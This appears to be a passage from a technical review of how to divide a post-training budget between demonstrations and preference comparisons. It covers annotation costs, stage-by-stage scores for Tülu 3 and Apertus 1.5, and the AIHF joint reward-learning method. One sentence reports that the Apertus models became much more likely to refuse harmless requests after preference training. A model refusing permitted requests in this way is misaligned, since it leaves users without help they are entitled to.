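So far, each demonstration has counted the same as each comparison, but *Balancing the Budget* also estimates what each one costs. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues took a figure of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration from a 2021 paper and $0.67 per comparison from a 2024 paper. They describe the human ratio as between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, but these figures give a range from about 1.5 to 1 down to 0.75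 to 1, where a demonstration is cheaper than a comparison.

The price used for human demonstrations is probably too low for difficult tasks. It comes from a paper on Dynabench, a platform where people write test examples for language models, and an expert's worked solution would cost much more. The budget also leaves out engineers' time and the cost of prompts, which the study assumes the developer already has.

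Computing costs are small compared with human labour. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 mathematics examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour, or less than 0.02 cents per example. The gap between data and computing costs is much smaller when GPT-4o writes the data, since a comparison cost only about six times as much to produce as to train on.

The study then replotted its Llama 3.1 8B results for instruction following and mathematics, assuming that a demonstration cost 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0.2 times as much as a comparison. Spending a large share of the budget on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. At most other prices, it was best to do some SFT first and then spend mainly on comparisons.

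Here is what $2,000 of human annotation buys at the study's prices, with comparisons at $0.67 each:

| Share of money on demonstrations | Demonstrations at $1.00 | Demonstrations at $0.50 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,492 |
| 25% | 500 | 1,000 | 2,238 |
| 10% | 200 | 400 | 2,686 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2,985 |

Every row totals between 2,000 and 4,000 examples, which is more than the size at which SFT alone clearly wins but well below the 10,000 at which Raghavendra and colleagues are most confident that combining helps. The 10 per cent rule is also unsafe to apply to a budget this small, because 10 per cent meant 1,000 demonstrations in the cold-start experiment but means only 200 to 400 here. The number of demonstrations a model needs to learn a format probably depends more on the format than on the size of the budget.

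For a task with an unfamiliar format, such as worked mathematics, buying about 1,000 demonstrations first is therefore safer. They take half the budget at $1.00 each or a quarter at $0.50, and the rest can go to comparisons. For summaries or general helpfulness, the untuned model's answers are closer to what people want, so spending 25 per cent on demonstrations is reasonable at either price.

A cheaper plan is to have a stronger model write the demonstrations. At GPT-4o's prices, 1,000 of them cost $2.30, which leaves enough of a $2,000 budget for about 2,980 human comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues never mixed human and synthetic data within a task, so they did not test this plan. The plan also depends on the stronger model's answers being good examples of what the developer's users want. If all the data can be synthetic, $2,000 buys about 870,000 demonstrations or 1.8 million comparisons,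 and the supply of good prompts becomes the limit.

Money for comparisons should go to new prompts before extra pairs for old ones. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open models from Meta's Llama 3.1. They enlarged a set of comparisons on 64,000 prompts to 383,000 pairs by matching the same answers in more combinations. On average, the larger set did no better than the original, but adding comparisons on new prompts helped. Prompts left out of SFT also worked slightly better for DPO than prompts already used in SFT, though the best mixture included both.

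### When both kinds of data carry the same information

On some tasks, the split hardly matters. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO all reached about 90 per cent accuracy, within 0.6 points of one another. Starting DPO after three epochs of SFT instead of nine lowered the score by only 0.28 points.

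The mathematics of the task explains why. Each question pair has only two possible labels, and their probabilities add up to one. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the correct label's probability divided by the wrong label's. The correct label then has probability $\sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang's version of DPO has no reference model, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta z).$$

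With $\beta=1$ the SFT and DPO losses are identical. With the $\beta$ of 0.2 that Feng and Yang used, both still push $z$ up on every example, but the size of the gradient is $1-\sigma(z)$ under SFT and $\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ under DPO. When the model is undecided ($z=0$), this is 0.5 for SFT and 0.1 for DPO. When the model already gives the right label a probability of 99.3 per cent ($z=5$), it is about 0.007 for SFT and 0.054 for DPO. Compared with SFT, a larger share of the gradient therefore goes to widening margins on examples the model already gets right, which may explain DPO's small gain after SFT.

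On an open-ended task such as summarization, the worse answer can't be inferred from the better one, so the model can learn something from a comparison that it could not learn from SFT on the same prompts.

In the Quora experiment, the combined arm classified only about 73 more of the 40,430 scoring pairs correctly than SFT alone, and Feng and Yang used those same pairs to choose the best checkpoint. Extra data mattered far more. With SFT alone, ten times as many labelled question pairs raised accuracy from 78.7 to 83.9 per cent, and another tenfold increase raised it to 88.7.

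The choice of weights to train also mattered more than the choice of loss. Training all of GPT-2's weights beat LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. DPO added 0.78 points to an SFT model trained with LoRA, but only 0.18 to one with all its weights trained. Since Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA throughout, their results could overstate how much comparisons help a developer who trains every weight. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one small model on a yes-or-no task, but the possibility is worth checking before relying on a 3 to 1 ratio.

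Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, using 131 poems. Adding DPO with 97 pairs that ranked Shakespeare's lines above the model's raised the score for overlap with the original text by 0.19 points. Using 65 pairs from poems kept out of SFT raised it by 0.28. Neither gain exceeds the standard deviation between repeated samples from one model, which was 0.28 points. With five pairs for each of the same 65 poems (325 in all), DPO never improved on its starting model. This test is much smaller than Tülu 3's, but it also suggests that more pairs on the same prompts are a poor use of money.

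### Scores after each stage in larger models

Developers of large open models use hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, far more than the 20,000 in the budget study. Their technical reports often give scores after each training stage, which offer some evidence about combined training at that scale.

The practice goes back to InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022). Human raters preferred the SFT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model, and preferred the RLHF model's answers to the SFT model's. They chose the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model over GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85 per cent of the time, and even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained the same way. But RLHF always started from an SFT model, so we can't tell from this experiment what the comparisons could do by themselves.

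Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts for SFT, then 271,000 comparisons for its 8-billion-weight model and 334,000 for its 70-billion-weight model. GPT-4o rated the answers being compared. A final stage used reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent pair of open models, released with their data and code. Their training began with SFT on a mixture that included 3.7 million text conversations, followed by RL and then DPO, with about 246,000 prompts for preference training.

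The table gives each model's average score on its developers' own set of tests. The two families used different tests, so scores aren't comparable between families.

| Model | After SFT | After the next stage | After the stage that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 (DPO) | 65.1 (RL) |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 (DPO) | 76.2 (RL) |
| Tülu 3, 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 (DPO) | 80.7 (RL) |
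| Apertus 1.5, 8B | 47.3 | 49.3 (RL) | 54.8 (DPO) |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | 52.2 | 55.3 (RL) | 61.2 (DPO) |

Preference training raised the average in all five models by 2.1 to 5.9 points, though some of that gain could be luck. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the 70B model with three random seeds, the average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, and they kept the best run. DPO added 3.6 points to this model, only a little more than the 2.6-point spread between seeds.

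The largest gains from DPO were in chat. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges whether an answer beats a reference answer, DPO raised Tülu 3 8B from 12.4 to 33.5 per cent and Apertus 1.5 70B from 25.9 to 59.4. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar pattern for a 1.9-billion-parameter model on its own test of about 300 prompts. DPO after SFT improved open-ended answers and writing, helped a little with following instructions, and left knowledge and reasoning essentially unchanged.

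Results on mathematics are less consistent. In the budget study, comparisons added little to SFT on GSM8K, a test of school problems. But DPO raised Tülu 3 8B from 76.2 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 31.5 to 42.0 per cent on MATH, a harder test. On MATH, DPO raised the 70B model's score by 8.6 points but lowered the 405B model's by 3.5. Tülu 3's comparisons cover many skills and include prompts from several mathematics datasets, which may help a model whose SFT data also covered many skills. The budget study, by contrast, trained each model on mathematics alone.

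Preference training also made some results worse. Tülu 3 8B's score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 on safety tests and from 86.2 to 83.9 on HumanEval, a programming test. Apertus 1.5 70B's score fell from 75.2 to 66.7 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The Apertus models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Even with good comparisons, preference training can produce a worse model than SFT alone, depending on the algorithm and its settings. Lambert and colleagues tried several preference methods on an early SFT model that scored 55.7. SimPO, a variant of DPO, scored 51.8 and 52.9 in two settings. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2, and PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, reached 55.5 at best. Only a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length beat the SFT model, and its scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 across settings.

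Apertus 1.5 also shows that the source of the answers matters. Xu and colleagues applied two kinds of DPO to the same 8B SFT model. Offline DPO used a fixed set of pairs written in advance by 24 other models, which is similar to buying a dataset. In online DPO, the model wrote eight new answers to each prompt during training, and a judge model picked the best and worst. On IFEval, the SFT model scored 80.2, offline DPO 80.0 and online DPO 86.1. On a multilingual version of the test, online DPO scored 81.4 and offline DPO 77.2. In Tülu 3, including answers from the model being trained also improved DPO results. The budget study used only fixed pairs, so it may understate the benefit of comparisons for a developer who can collect them on the model's own answers.

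These recipes split their data very differently from the best split in the budget study. About 78 per cent of Tülu 3 8B's prompt uses are for SFT, and Olmo 3, another family of open models, used roughly 2.3 million demonstrations and 200,000 comparisons for its 7B reasoning model, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). This doesn't show that a high share of demonstrations is better. The developers were teaching many skills at once, with cheap synthetic data, and Lambert and colleagues stopped adding SFT data partly to save other prompts for preference training, although more SFT data was still raising scores. None of these projects reports comparing different splits of the same total number of examples on the same model.

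The stage-by-stage tables for Tülu 3 and Apertus 1.5 start from the SFT model and have no row for the pretrained model or for a model that went straight from pretraining to DPO. Their gains therefore measure only what comparisons add after SFT. *EngGPT2* (2026) includes a score from before SFT. Its model solved 47 per cent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, before SFT, 53 per cent after it and 70 per cent after a further stage called APO, which is probably a variant of preference training. But the test has only 30 problems, and *EngGPT2* also has no run that skipped SFT.

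The closest thing to the missing arm is the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, with no SFT or DPO, on about 105,000 prompts in each of four areas. The rewards came from checking answers instead of comparing them, so RL-Zero shows that a pretrained model can begin reinforcement learning without demonstrations, but not whether it could learn as much from comparisons alone.

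## Learning one reward from both kinds of data

In the usual pipeline, SFT followed by RLHF, the reward model learns nothing from the demonstrations. In *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which fits one reward model to both demonstrations and preferences and trains the language model against it. The paper has had several titles, and the version at the ICLR machine-learning conference is *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025).

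Li and colleagues also see a mismatch in the pipeline. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of answers, but the language model it scores keeps changing, so the scores may become unreliable as the answers drift away from that set.

### The objective and its gradient

AIHF has an inner problem and an outer one. The inner problem is the one RLHF already solves, with the ideal solution $\pi^*_\phi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$. The outer problem chooses the reward model's weights $\phi$:

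$$\max_\phi\;\; w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}}\big[\log \pi^*_\phi(y\mid x)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma(d)\big].$$

The comparison term is the Bradley–Terry likelihood, where $d$ is the better answer's score minus the other answer's score. The demonstration term resembles SFT in rewarding high probability for the demonstrated answers. But that probability comes from the model that is optimal for the current reward, so training can raise it only by changing the reward so that its optimal model is more likely to write the demonstrations. The weight $w_1$ sets how much the demonstrations count. With $w_1=0$, the reward depends on comparisons alone and AIHF reduces to ordinary RLHF. Without the comparison term, it becomes inverse reinforcement learning.

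To see how a demonstration changes the reward, take the logarithm of $\pi^*_\phi$, which is $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r_\phi/\beta-\log Z_\phi$, where $Z_\phi$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference model doesn't depend on $\phi$, so it drops out of the gradient. The gradient of $\log Z_\phi$ is the average of $\nabla r_\phi/\beta$ over answers that the optimal model writes itself. Adding the Bradley–Terry gradient gives

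$$\frac{w_1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{demo}}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\Big[(1-\sigma(d))\big(\nabla r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The comparison half raises the score of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, and its factor $1-\sigma(d)$ shrinks as the better answer's lead $d$ grows. The demonstration half raises the score of the demonstrated answer and lowers that of the model's own answer. It has no such factor, and fades only as the model's answers become like the demonstrations.

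### The algorithm

The exact gradient needs answers from a language model fully trained on the current reward. Producing one for every update would be far too slow, so AIHF alternates between small updates to the two models:

1. Choose a starting language model and a starting reward model. In their 7B experiments, Li and colleagues built both from the same SFT checkpoint.
2. Have the current language model answer a batch of prompts from the demonstration set.
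3. Update the reward model. Raise the scores of the demonstrations and of the better answers in a batch of comparisons, and lower the scores of the model's own answers and of the worse answers.
4. Train the language model on the new reward, with the KL penalty, using PPO or another preference method.
5. Go back to step 2.

Updating the reward in step 3 fixes the mismatch because the reward model keeps training on what the language model currently writes. Li and colleagues also prove a guarantee on the algorithm's performance after a finite number of steps. The algorithm takes more computation than DPO on a fixed dataset, which trains only one network and generates no new answers. Developers must keep two networks in training and generate new answers in every round, and PPO adds a third network that estimates the value of unfinished answers.

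Training one reward model on both kinds of data began slightly before AIHF. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), the reward model learns to rank reference answers above several samples from the language model while also learning from human comparisons. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a method such as DPO trains the language model on the results. This approach starts from a ranking loss, whereas Li and colleagues derive AIHF's reward update from the likelihood of the demonstrations.

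Several of AIHF's authors restated it in October 2026 in the tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues. This version has two weights, $\gamma$ for demonstrations and $\alpha$ for comparisons, and the reward model minimises

$$-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y$ is a demonstration and $y'$ the current model's answer to the same prompt. The tutorial puts the demonstrations inside $\log\sigma$ because the plain difference in scores has no upper limit, so a reward model could keep improving its objective just by inflating the gap. With this change, a demonstration becomes a synthetic comparison that is refreshed in every round, and the reward step is ordinary Bradley–Terry training on a pool of raters' pairs and synthetic ones.

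### Multiplying odds or pooling counts

Li and colleagues use a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, to explain why a shared reward should beat the pipeline. Suppose that $\beta=1$, that 80 of 100 demonstrations give A and 20 give B, and that A wins 6 of 10 comparisons.

In the pipeline, SFT copies the demonstrations, so the SFT model gives A with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The reward model learns from the comparisons that A's odds of winning are 6 to 4, or 1.5 to 1. Reinforcement learning then multiplies these odds, giving 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.857.

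AIHF starts from a reference that gives both answers the same probability. Let $\Delta$ be A's lead in score. The optimal model then gives A with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins a comparison. A demonstration of A and a comparison won by A are therefore the same evidence, and the two datasets merge into one:

$$(80+6)\,\log\sigma(\Delta)+(20+4)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

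The maximum is at $\sigma(\Delta)=86/110=0.782$.

The table repeats the calculation for two other datasets. Li and colleagues' own example is the one with evenly split demonstrations.

| Demonstrations (A–B) | Comparisons (A–B) | Pipeline | AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 6–4 | 0.857 | 0.782 |
| 50–50 | 6–4 | 0.600 | 0.509 |
| 8–2 | 60–40 | 0.857 | 0.618 |

The pipeline gives 0.857 in two very different situations because it uses only the proportions in each dataset, not its size. Ten comparisons are very weak evidence, since a 6 to 4 split is compatible with a true preference for A anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. But the pipeline gives them the same weight as it would give ten thousand. This is why Li and colleagues expect AIHF to help most when a developer has much more of one kind of data than of the other.

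AIHF's objective, however, averages over each dataset separately, so the counts pool as above only if $w_1$ equals the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons, here 10. With $w_1=1$, the ten comparisons together get as much weight as the hundred demonstrations, and A's probability is 0.7.

The figure of 0.782 is a better estimate than 0.857 of what people would choose, but it is not obviously a better answer. Suppose that writers and raters both favour A 70 per cent of the time and that data are unlimited. AIHF then settles on 0.7, while the pipeline counts the preference twice, multiplying the 7 to 3 odds by themselves, and settles on 0.845. But a developer usually wants good answers, and if 70 per cent of people think A is better, a model that gives A 84 per cent of the time is arguably more useful.

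The two aims can be pursued separately. A developer could take the reward that AIHF learned from the 110 data points and train a final model on it with a weaker penalty. Halving $\beta$ at that stage squares the odds and raises A's probability from 0.782 to 0.928. The argument for AIHF is that its reward is more accurate, which does not determine how hard to optimise that reward.

### How the counting changes in practice

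The simple result depends on $\beta=1$, a reference model that gives each response equal probability, and the exact likelihood. Real training usually departs from at least one of these conditions. The table recalculates the example with demonstrations split 80–20 and comparisons split 6–4, changing one condition at a time and keeping the relative weight of demonstrations to comparisons at 100 to 10.

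| Condition changed | Pipeline | AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.782 |
| $\beta=0.1$ instead of 1 | 0.996 | 0.801 |
| AIHF's reference is the SFT model | 0.857 | 0.809 |
| Demonstrations inside $\log\sigma$, as in the 2026 tutorial | 0.857 | 0.659 |

With $\beta=0.1$, a typical value for DPO, the pipeline raises the comparison odds to the tenth power and outputs A almost every time. AIHF's output hardly changes, because its reward must still reproduce the demonstrations.

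When the SFT model is the reference, the demonstrations count twice, once through the reference and once through the reward. The reference already reproduces the 80–20 split, so fitting the demonstrations requires no further change in the scores, and any change made to fit the comparisons worsens that fit. As a result, the comparisons can shift A's probability by less than one percentage point.

The $\log\sigma$ version departs furthest from pooled counts. Its demonstration pairs matter only when the model's answer differs from the demonstration, and each pair's push weakens as the reward model becomes confident. With demonstrations alone, the pushes toward and away from A balance when $0.8\,(1-p)^2=0.2\,p^2$, where $p$ is A's probability. This gives odds of 2 to 1 for A, instead of the demonstrators' 4 to 1. The tutorial's version is still a sensible training rule, but the pooling argument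 does not describe what it computes.

A demonstration and a comparison carry the same information only when there are two possible answers. When there are many, a demonstration shows one answer chosen over all the others, whereas a comparison covers only two. If raters compare A with B and the language model starts writing a bad answer C, the comparisons contain no direct evidence about C. In AIHF, C appears among the language model's own answers, and the reward model lowers its score because no demonstrator wrote it. This is a better reason to expect gains from AIHF than the arithmetic of pooled counts, but it holds only as far as the demonstrations cover the good answers, because the reward model also lowers the score of a good answer that nobody demonstrated.

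### The assumption of a shared reward

Pooling makes sense only if writers and raters are expressing the same preferences. They may not be, because a writer is limited by ability and time, while a rater may recognise a better answer than they could have written. In Li and colleagues' evenly split example, the right estimate depends on why the writers split 50–50. If they consider A and B equally good, AIHF's estimate near 0.5 is right and the pipeline gives too much weight to ten comparisons. If they didn't care which answer they gave, their demonstrations contain no information about quality, so the comparisons are the only evidence and the pipeline's 0.6 is the right estimate.

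Research on robot learning often describes this difference with a rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow their preferences. Given two answers, a person with coefficient $\rho$ chooses A with probability $\sigma(\rho\Delta)$. At $\rho=0$ the choice is random, and at a high $\rho$ the person almost always chooses the better answer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for measuring the coefficient separately for each type of feedback instead of assuming one default value. It found that overestimating people's rationality made the learned reward much worse. When people acted very suboptimally, comparisons became more informative than demonstrations, even with the same coefficient for both.

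AIHF sets these coefficients without measuring them. Its formulas give raters a coefficient of 1 and demonstrators a coefficient of $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ determines both how far the language model can move from the reference and how reliable the demonstrators are assumed to be. At $\beta=0.1$, if raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, AIHF assumes that writers choose A about 98 per cent of the time, which few people who run annotation projects would find plausible.

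Changing $w_1$ doesn't fix this. A low $w_1$ makes the demonstrations count less, but the reward model is still trained as if a highly reliable writer had chosen each one. Developers who suspect that their writers were careless can check cheaply by having raters compare a few hundred demonstrations with the model's own answers. If the raters don't clearly prefer the demonstrations, synthetic pairs that always rank them higher will teach the reward model false preferences. Li and colleagues' experiments on film reviews and simulated robots are also relevant to demonstration quality.

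### Results with a 1-billion-weight model

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains pairs of chatbot answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used Pythia-1B, a small open model, with 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. A public reward model, beaver-7b-v3.0-reward, scored the final answers.

| Comparisons | RLHF | AIHF | AIHF's lead |
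|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.710 | 1.167 | 0.457 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 1.190 | 0.294 |

AIHF scores higher than RLHF at both dataset sizes, but its lead shrinks by about a third when the number of comparisons doubles. Doubling them adds 0.186 to RLHF's score and only 0.023 to AIHF's. This fits the argument that a shared reward matters most when comparisons are scarce. It also suggests that the advantage could become small at the sizes large developers use, though two data points can't show how far it would shrink.

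The scores have no natural unit. If the judge's scale behaved exactly like a Bradley–Terry reward, a lead of 0.457 would mean that raters prefer the AIHF answer about 61 per cent of the time, and a lead of 0.294 about 57 per cent. These are useful margins, but they depend on how well a single reward model matches the raters' preferences. AIHF trains its language model to score well on a reward model, so an independent human check matters more than usual.

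The demonstrations are a bigger problem. They are the "chosen" answers from HH itself, so a rater had already picked each one over another answer. Because they reflect raters' judgements and come from the same source as the comparisons, the assumption of a shared reward holds almost by construction. Demonstrations from separate writers might not agree so well with the raters.

The 10,000 demonstrations are chosen answers from HH, so a developer with that dataset also has the rejected answer for each one. Keeping both would have given RLHF up to 10,000 more comparisons without collecting new data. RLHF was still improving quickly with more pairs, so a baseline that kept them might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows only that when a dataset has lost its rejected answers, AIHF learns more from the remaining answers than the pipeline does.

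Both methods in the table use both kinds of data, so the lead measures the value of combining them through a shared reward instead of in sequence. It doesn't show whether a developer should buy demonstrations.

### Results with a 7-billion-weight model

For a larger test, Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on comparisons from UltraFeedback and demonstrations from UltraChat, a large set of synthetic dialogues. They measured the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a suite of tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. The demonstration-only method was SPIN, which learns from demonstrations and the model's own answers.

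| Model | Data used after the starting checkpoint | Average | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 59.46 | – |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | 60.35 | +0.89 |
| DPO | Comparisons | 63.19 | +3.73 |
| AIHF | Both | 64.75 | +5.29 |

The combination scores 1.56 points higher than the better single arm. If the separate gains were additive, it would score 64.08, so the interaction is +0.67. Although the four-arm design looks complete, two confounds make both the lead and the interaction hard to interpret.

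The starting model, mistral-7b-sft-beta, had already been trained with SFT on UltraChat, so the DPO arm did not learn from preferences alone, and SPIN's small gain came from a second pass over demonstrations the model had already seen. AIHF also initialised its reward model from the SFT checkpoint, so the reward model started from weights trained on the demonstrations. The comparison therefore tests only whether reusing demonstrations after SFT helps, and it does modestly, unless the second confound explains the gain.

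That confound is the training algorithm. At this size, Li and colleagues replaced PPO with online DPO, in which the reward model ranked new answers. The DPO baseline was trained offline on the fixed pairs in UltraFeedback. In Apertus 1.5, online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points on IFEval without any extra demonstrations. The tests differ, so we can't assume the same gain here, but a lead of 1.56 is small enough that the switch to online training could account for all of it.

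An additional arm running online DPO with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone would distinguish between the two explanations. If it matched AIHF, the demonstrations would have added nothing beyond SFT. Li and colleagues had such a reward model, which they compared with AIHF's on a different benchmark.

### Is the reward model itself better?

That benchmark is RewardBench, which gives a reward model pairs of answers and measures how often it scores the better one higher. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. RewardBench is more relevant to AIHF's central argument than the 7B scores are, because that argument is about the accuracy of the reward. The 2026 tutorial reprints the results. The table rounds the AIHF model's Chat score to one decimal place, and the score can be calculated from the other categories and the average.

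| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 95.11 | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
| AIHF | 94.4 | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |
| Difference | −0.7 | −1.21 | +0.29 | +7.53 | +1.48 |

The whole gain comes from the Reasoning category, where the pairs set correct solutions against faulty ones. Its score rises by 7.53 points, which adds 1.88 to the average, while the other three categories together take away 0.40. The demonstrations did not make the reward model a better judge of conversation, even though they were dialogues. The AIHF reward model did slightly worse in the chat categories, and both models are close to guessing on Chat Hard, which contains pairs designed to be difficult to tell apart.

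The gain may arise because UltraChat's answers came from a stronger model than Mistral 7B, so pairs that rank them above Mistral's own answers teach the reward model to spot a weaker model's mistakes. That would help most on tasks where answers are clearly right or wrong. Nobody has tested this, and some of the gain might also be random variation, since the comparison is between two single training runs.

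The recipe for this reward model was simpler than the AIHF algorithm. According to the tutorial, the base model wrote the rejected answers for UltraChat prompts, and the reward model then trained on these pairs together with UltraFeedback. The tutorial mentions no alternation between the two models. The benchmark therefore tests whether adding synthetic comparisons to human-style ones improves a reward model, but not whether it is worth refreshing the reward as the language model changes, which is the part of AIHF that takes more compute. The combined reward model also trained on more pairs than the one it was compared with. A fair control would have given the other model the same number of pairs, with the extra ones drawn from other sources.

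For comparison, the tutorial includes a third reward, which uses a DPO model's gain $g$ over its reference model as a score. That score averaged 51.21 per cent on RewardBench, barely better than guessing, while a separate reward model trained on comparisons averaged 71.15 per cent. A developer who needs a score to filter answers or to inspect what training has rewarded therefore has a reason to train an explicit reward model, with or without demonstrations.

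### Evidence from other groups

No other group seems to have published a replication of AIHF. The October 2026 tutorial comes from an overlapping team and relies on the same experiments, including the starting checkpoint and the reward comparison. The main follow-up, *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, is also from the same group and keeps only the demonstration half of the objective. Direct AIHF, a variant by Li and colleagues that uses less compute and drops the separate reward model, is closer to DPO with an added SFT term.

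The nearest independent work, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, cites AIHF as a method that learns from both kinds of data, but doesn't run it. The paper learns a reward from demonstrations alone. Its DPO arms don't use raters' comparisons either. Each pair ranks a demonstration written by GPT-5.1 above a saved answer from the model being trained. The DPO-only models failed to beat their starting models, so ranking demonstrations above a model's own answers doesn't guarantee a gain, even when the demonstrations come from a much stronger model. This result isn't evidence against training on raters' labels, since the pairs contained none.

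The same study offers some support for one part of AIHF's reasoning. After further training on a reward learned from demonstrations, the SFT model won 85.8 per cent of decided comparisons against the original model, compared with 79.0 per cent for SFT alone. The language model had already trained on those demonstrations, so the extra gain came from using them again as a source of reward. Li and colleagues' 7B experiment was too confounded to isolate this effect. It appears here, although with a reward learned without any preference comparisons.

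## Adding a demonstration term to preference training

Full AIHF trains a reward model and a language model at the same time. A method that takes less compute puts both kinds of data into a single loss on the language model, with a DPO term for the comparisons and a weighted SFT term for the example answers. It needs no reward model and no newly generated answers, so it takes little more compute than DPO.

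Li and colleagues call their version Direct AIHF. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reached the same loss by another argument and named it Regularized Preference Optimization. Both minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{Q}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of answers to copy. In Direct AIHF, the weight $\lambda$ is $w_1$. In Regularized Preference Optimization it is $\eta\beta$, where $\beta$ is DPO's usual parameter and $\eta$ sets the strength of the copying.

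### Two derivations of one loss

Direct AIHF is full AIHF with the substitution that turns RLHF into DPO. Writing the reward as $\beta g(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt makes the model in training the optimal model for that reward, and turns the demonstration half of the objective into ordinary SFT. The substitution loses nothing in theory, because each reward (up to a constant per prompt) has exactly one optimal model. The two methods differ in practice because full AIHF also trains on new answers scored by a separate network.

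Liu and colleagues start from the errors of a learned reward. A finite set of comparisons says little about answers unlike those in the data, so a model that trains hard against the reward can drift towards answers whose high scores are mistakes. Their remedy is to choose the model that does best under the worst reward that still fits the comparisons:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r).$$

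Here $y$ is the model's answer and $y_0$ comes from a baseline that the data cover well, such as the preferred answers. The inner minimization finds a reward that explains the comparisons but scores the model's answers as low as possible relative to the baseline's. The model therefore gains nothing from high scores that the comparisons don't support.

Solving this directly would be hard, but it simplifies. Under some conditions on the set of possible rewards, the maximum and the minimum can change places. For a fixed reward, the best model is the familiar $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and the value it achieves is $\beta\log Z_r$, where $Z_r$ makes its probabilities add up to one. What remains is to minimise

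$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r).$$

Since $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$, the expression in brackets equals $-\beta\log\pi_r(y_0\mid x)$ plus a constant. The penalty on the reward therefore becomes an SFT loss on the baseline's answers with weight $\eta\beta$, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes the DPO loss.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single comparison in which answer A beats answer B. Plain DPO can reach its minimum even if B's probability moves to C, an answer that isn't in the data. Adding an SFT term on A leaves only one minimum, where A has probability one.

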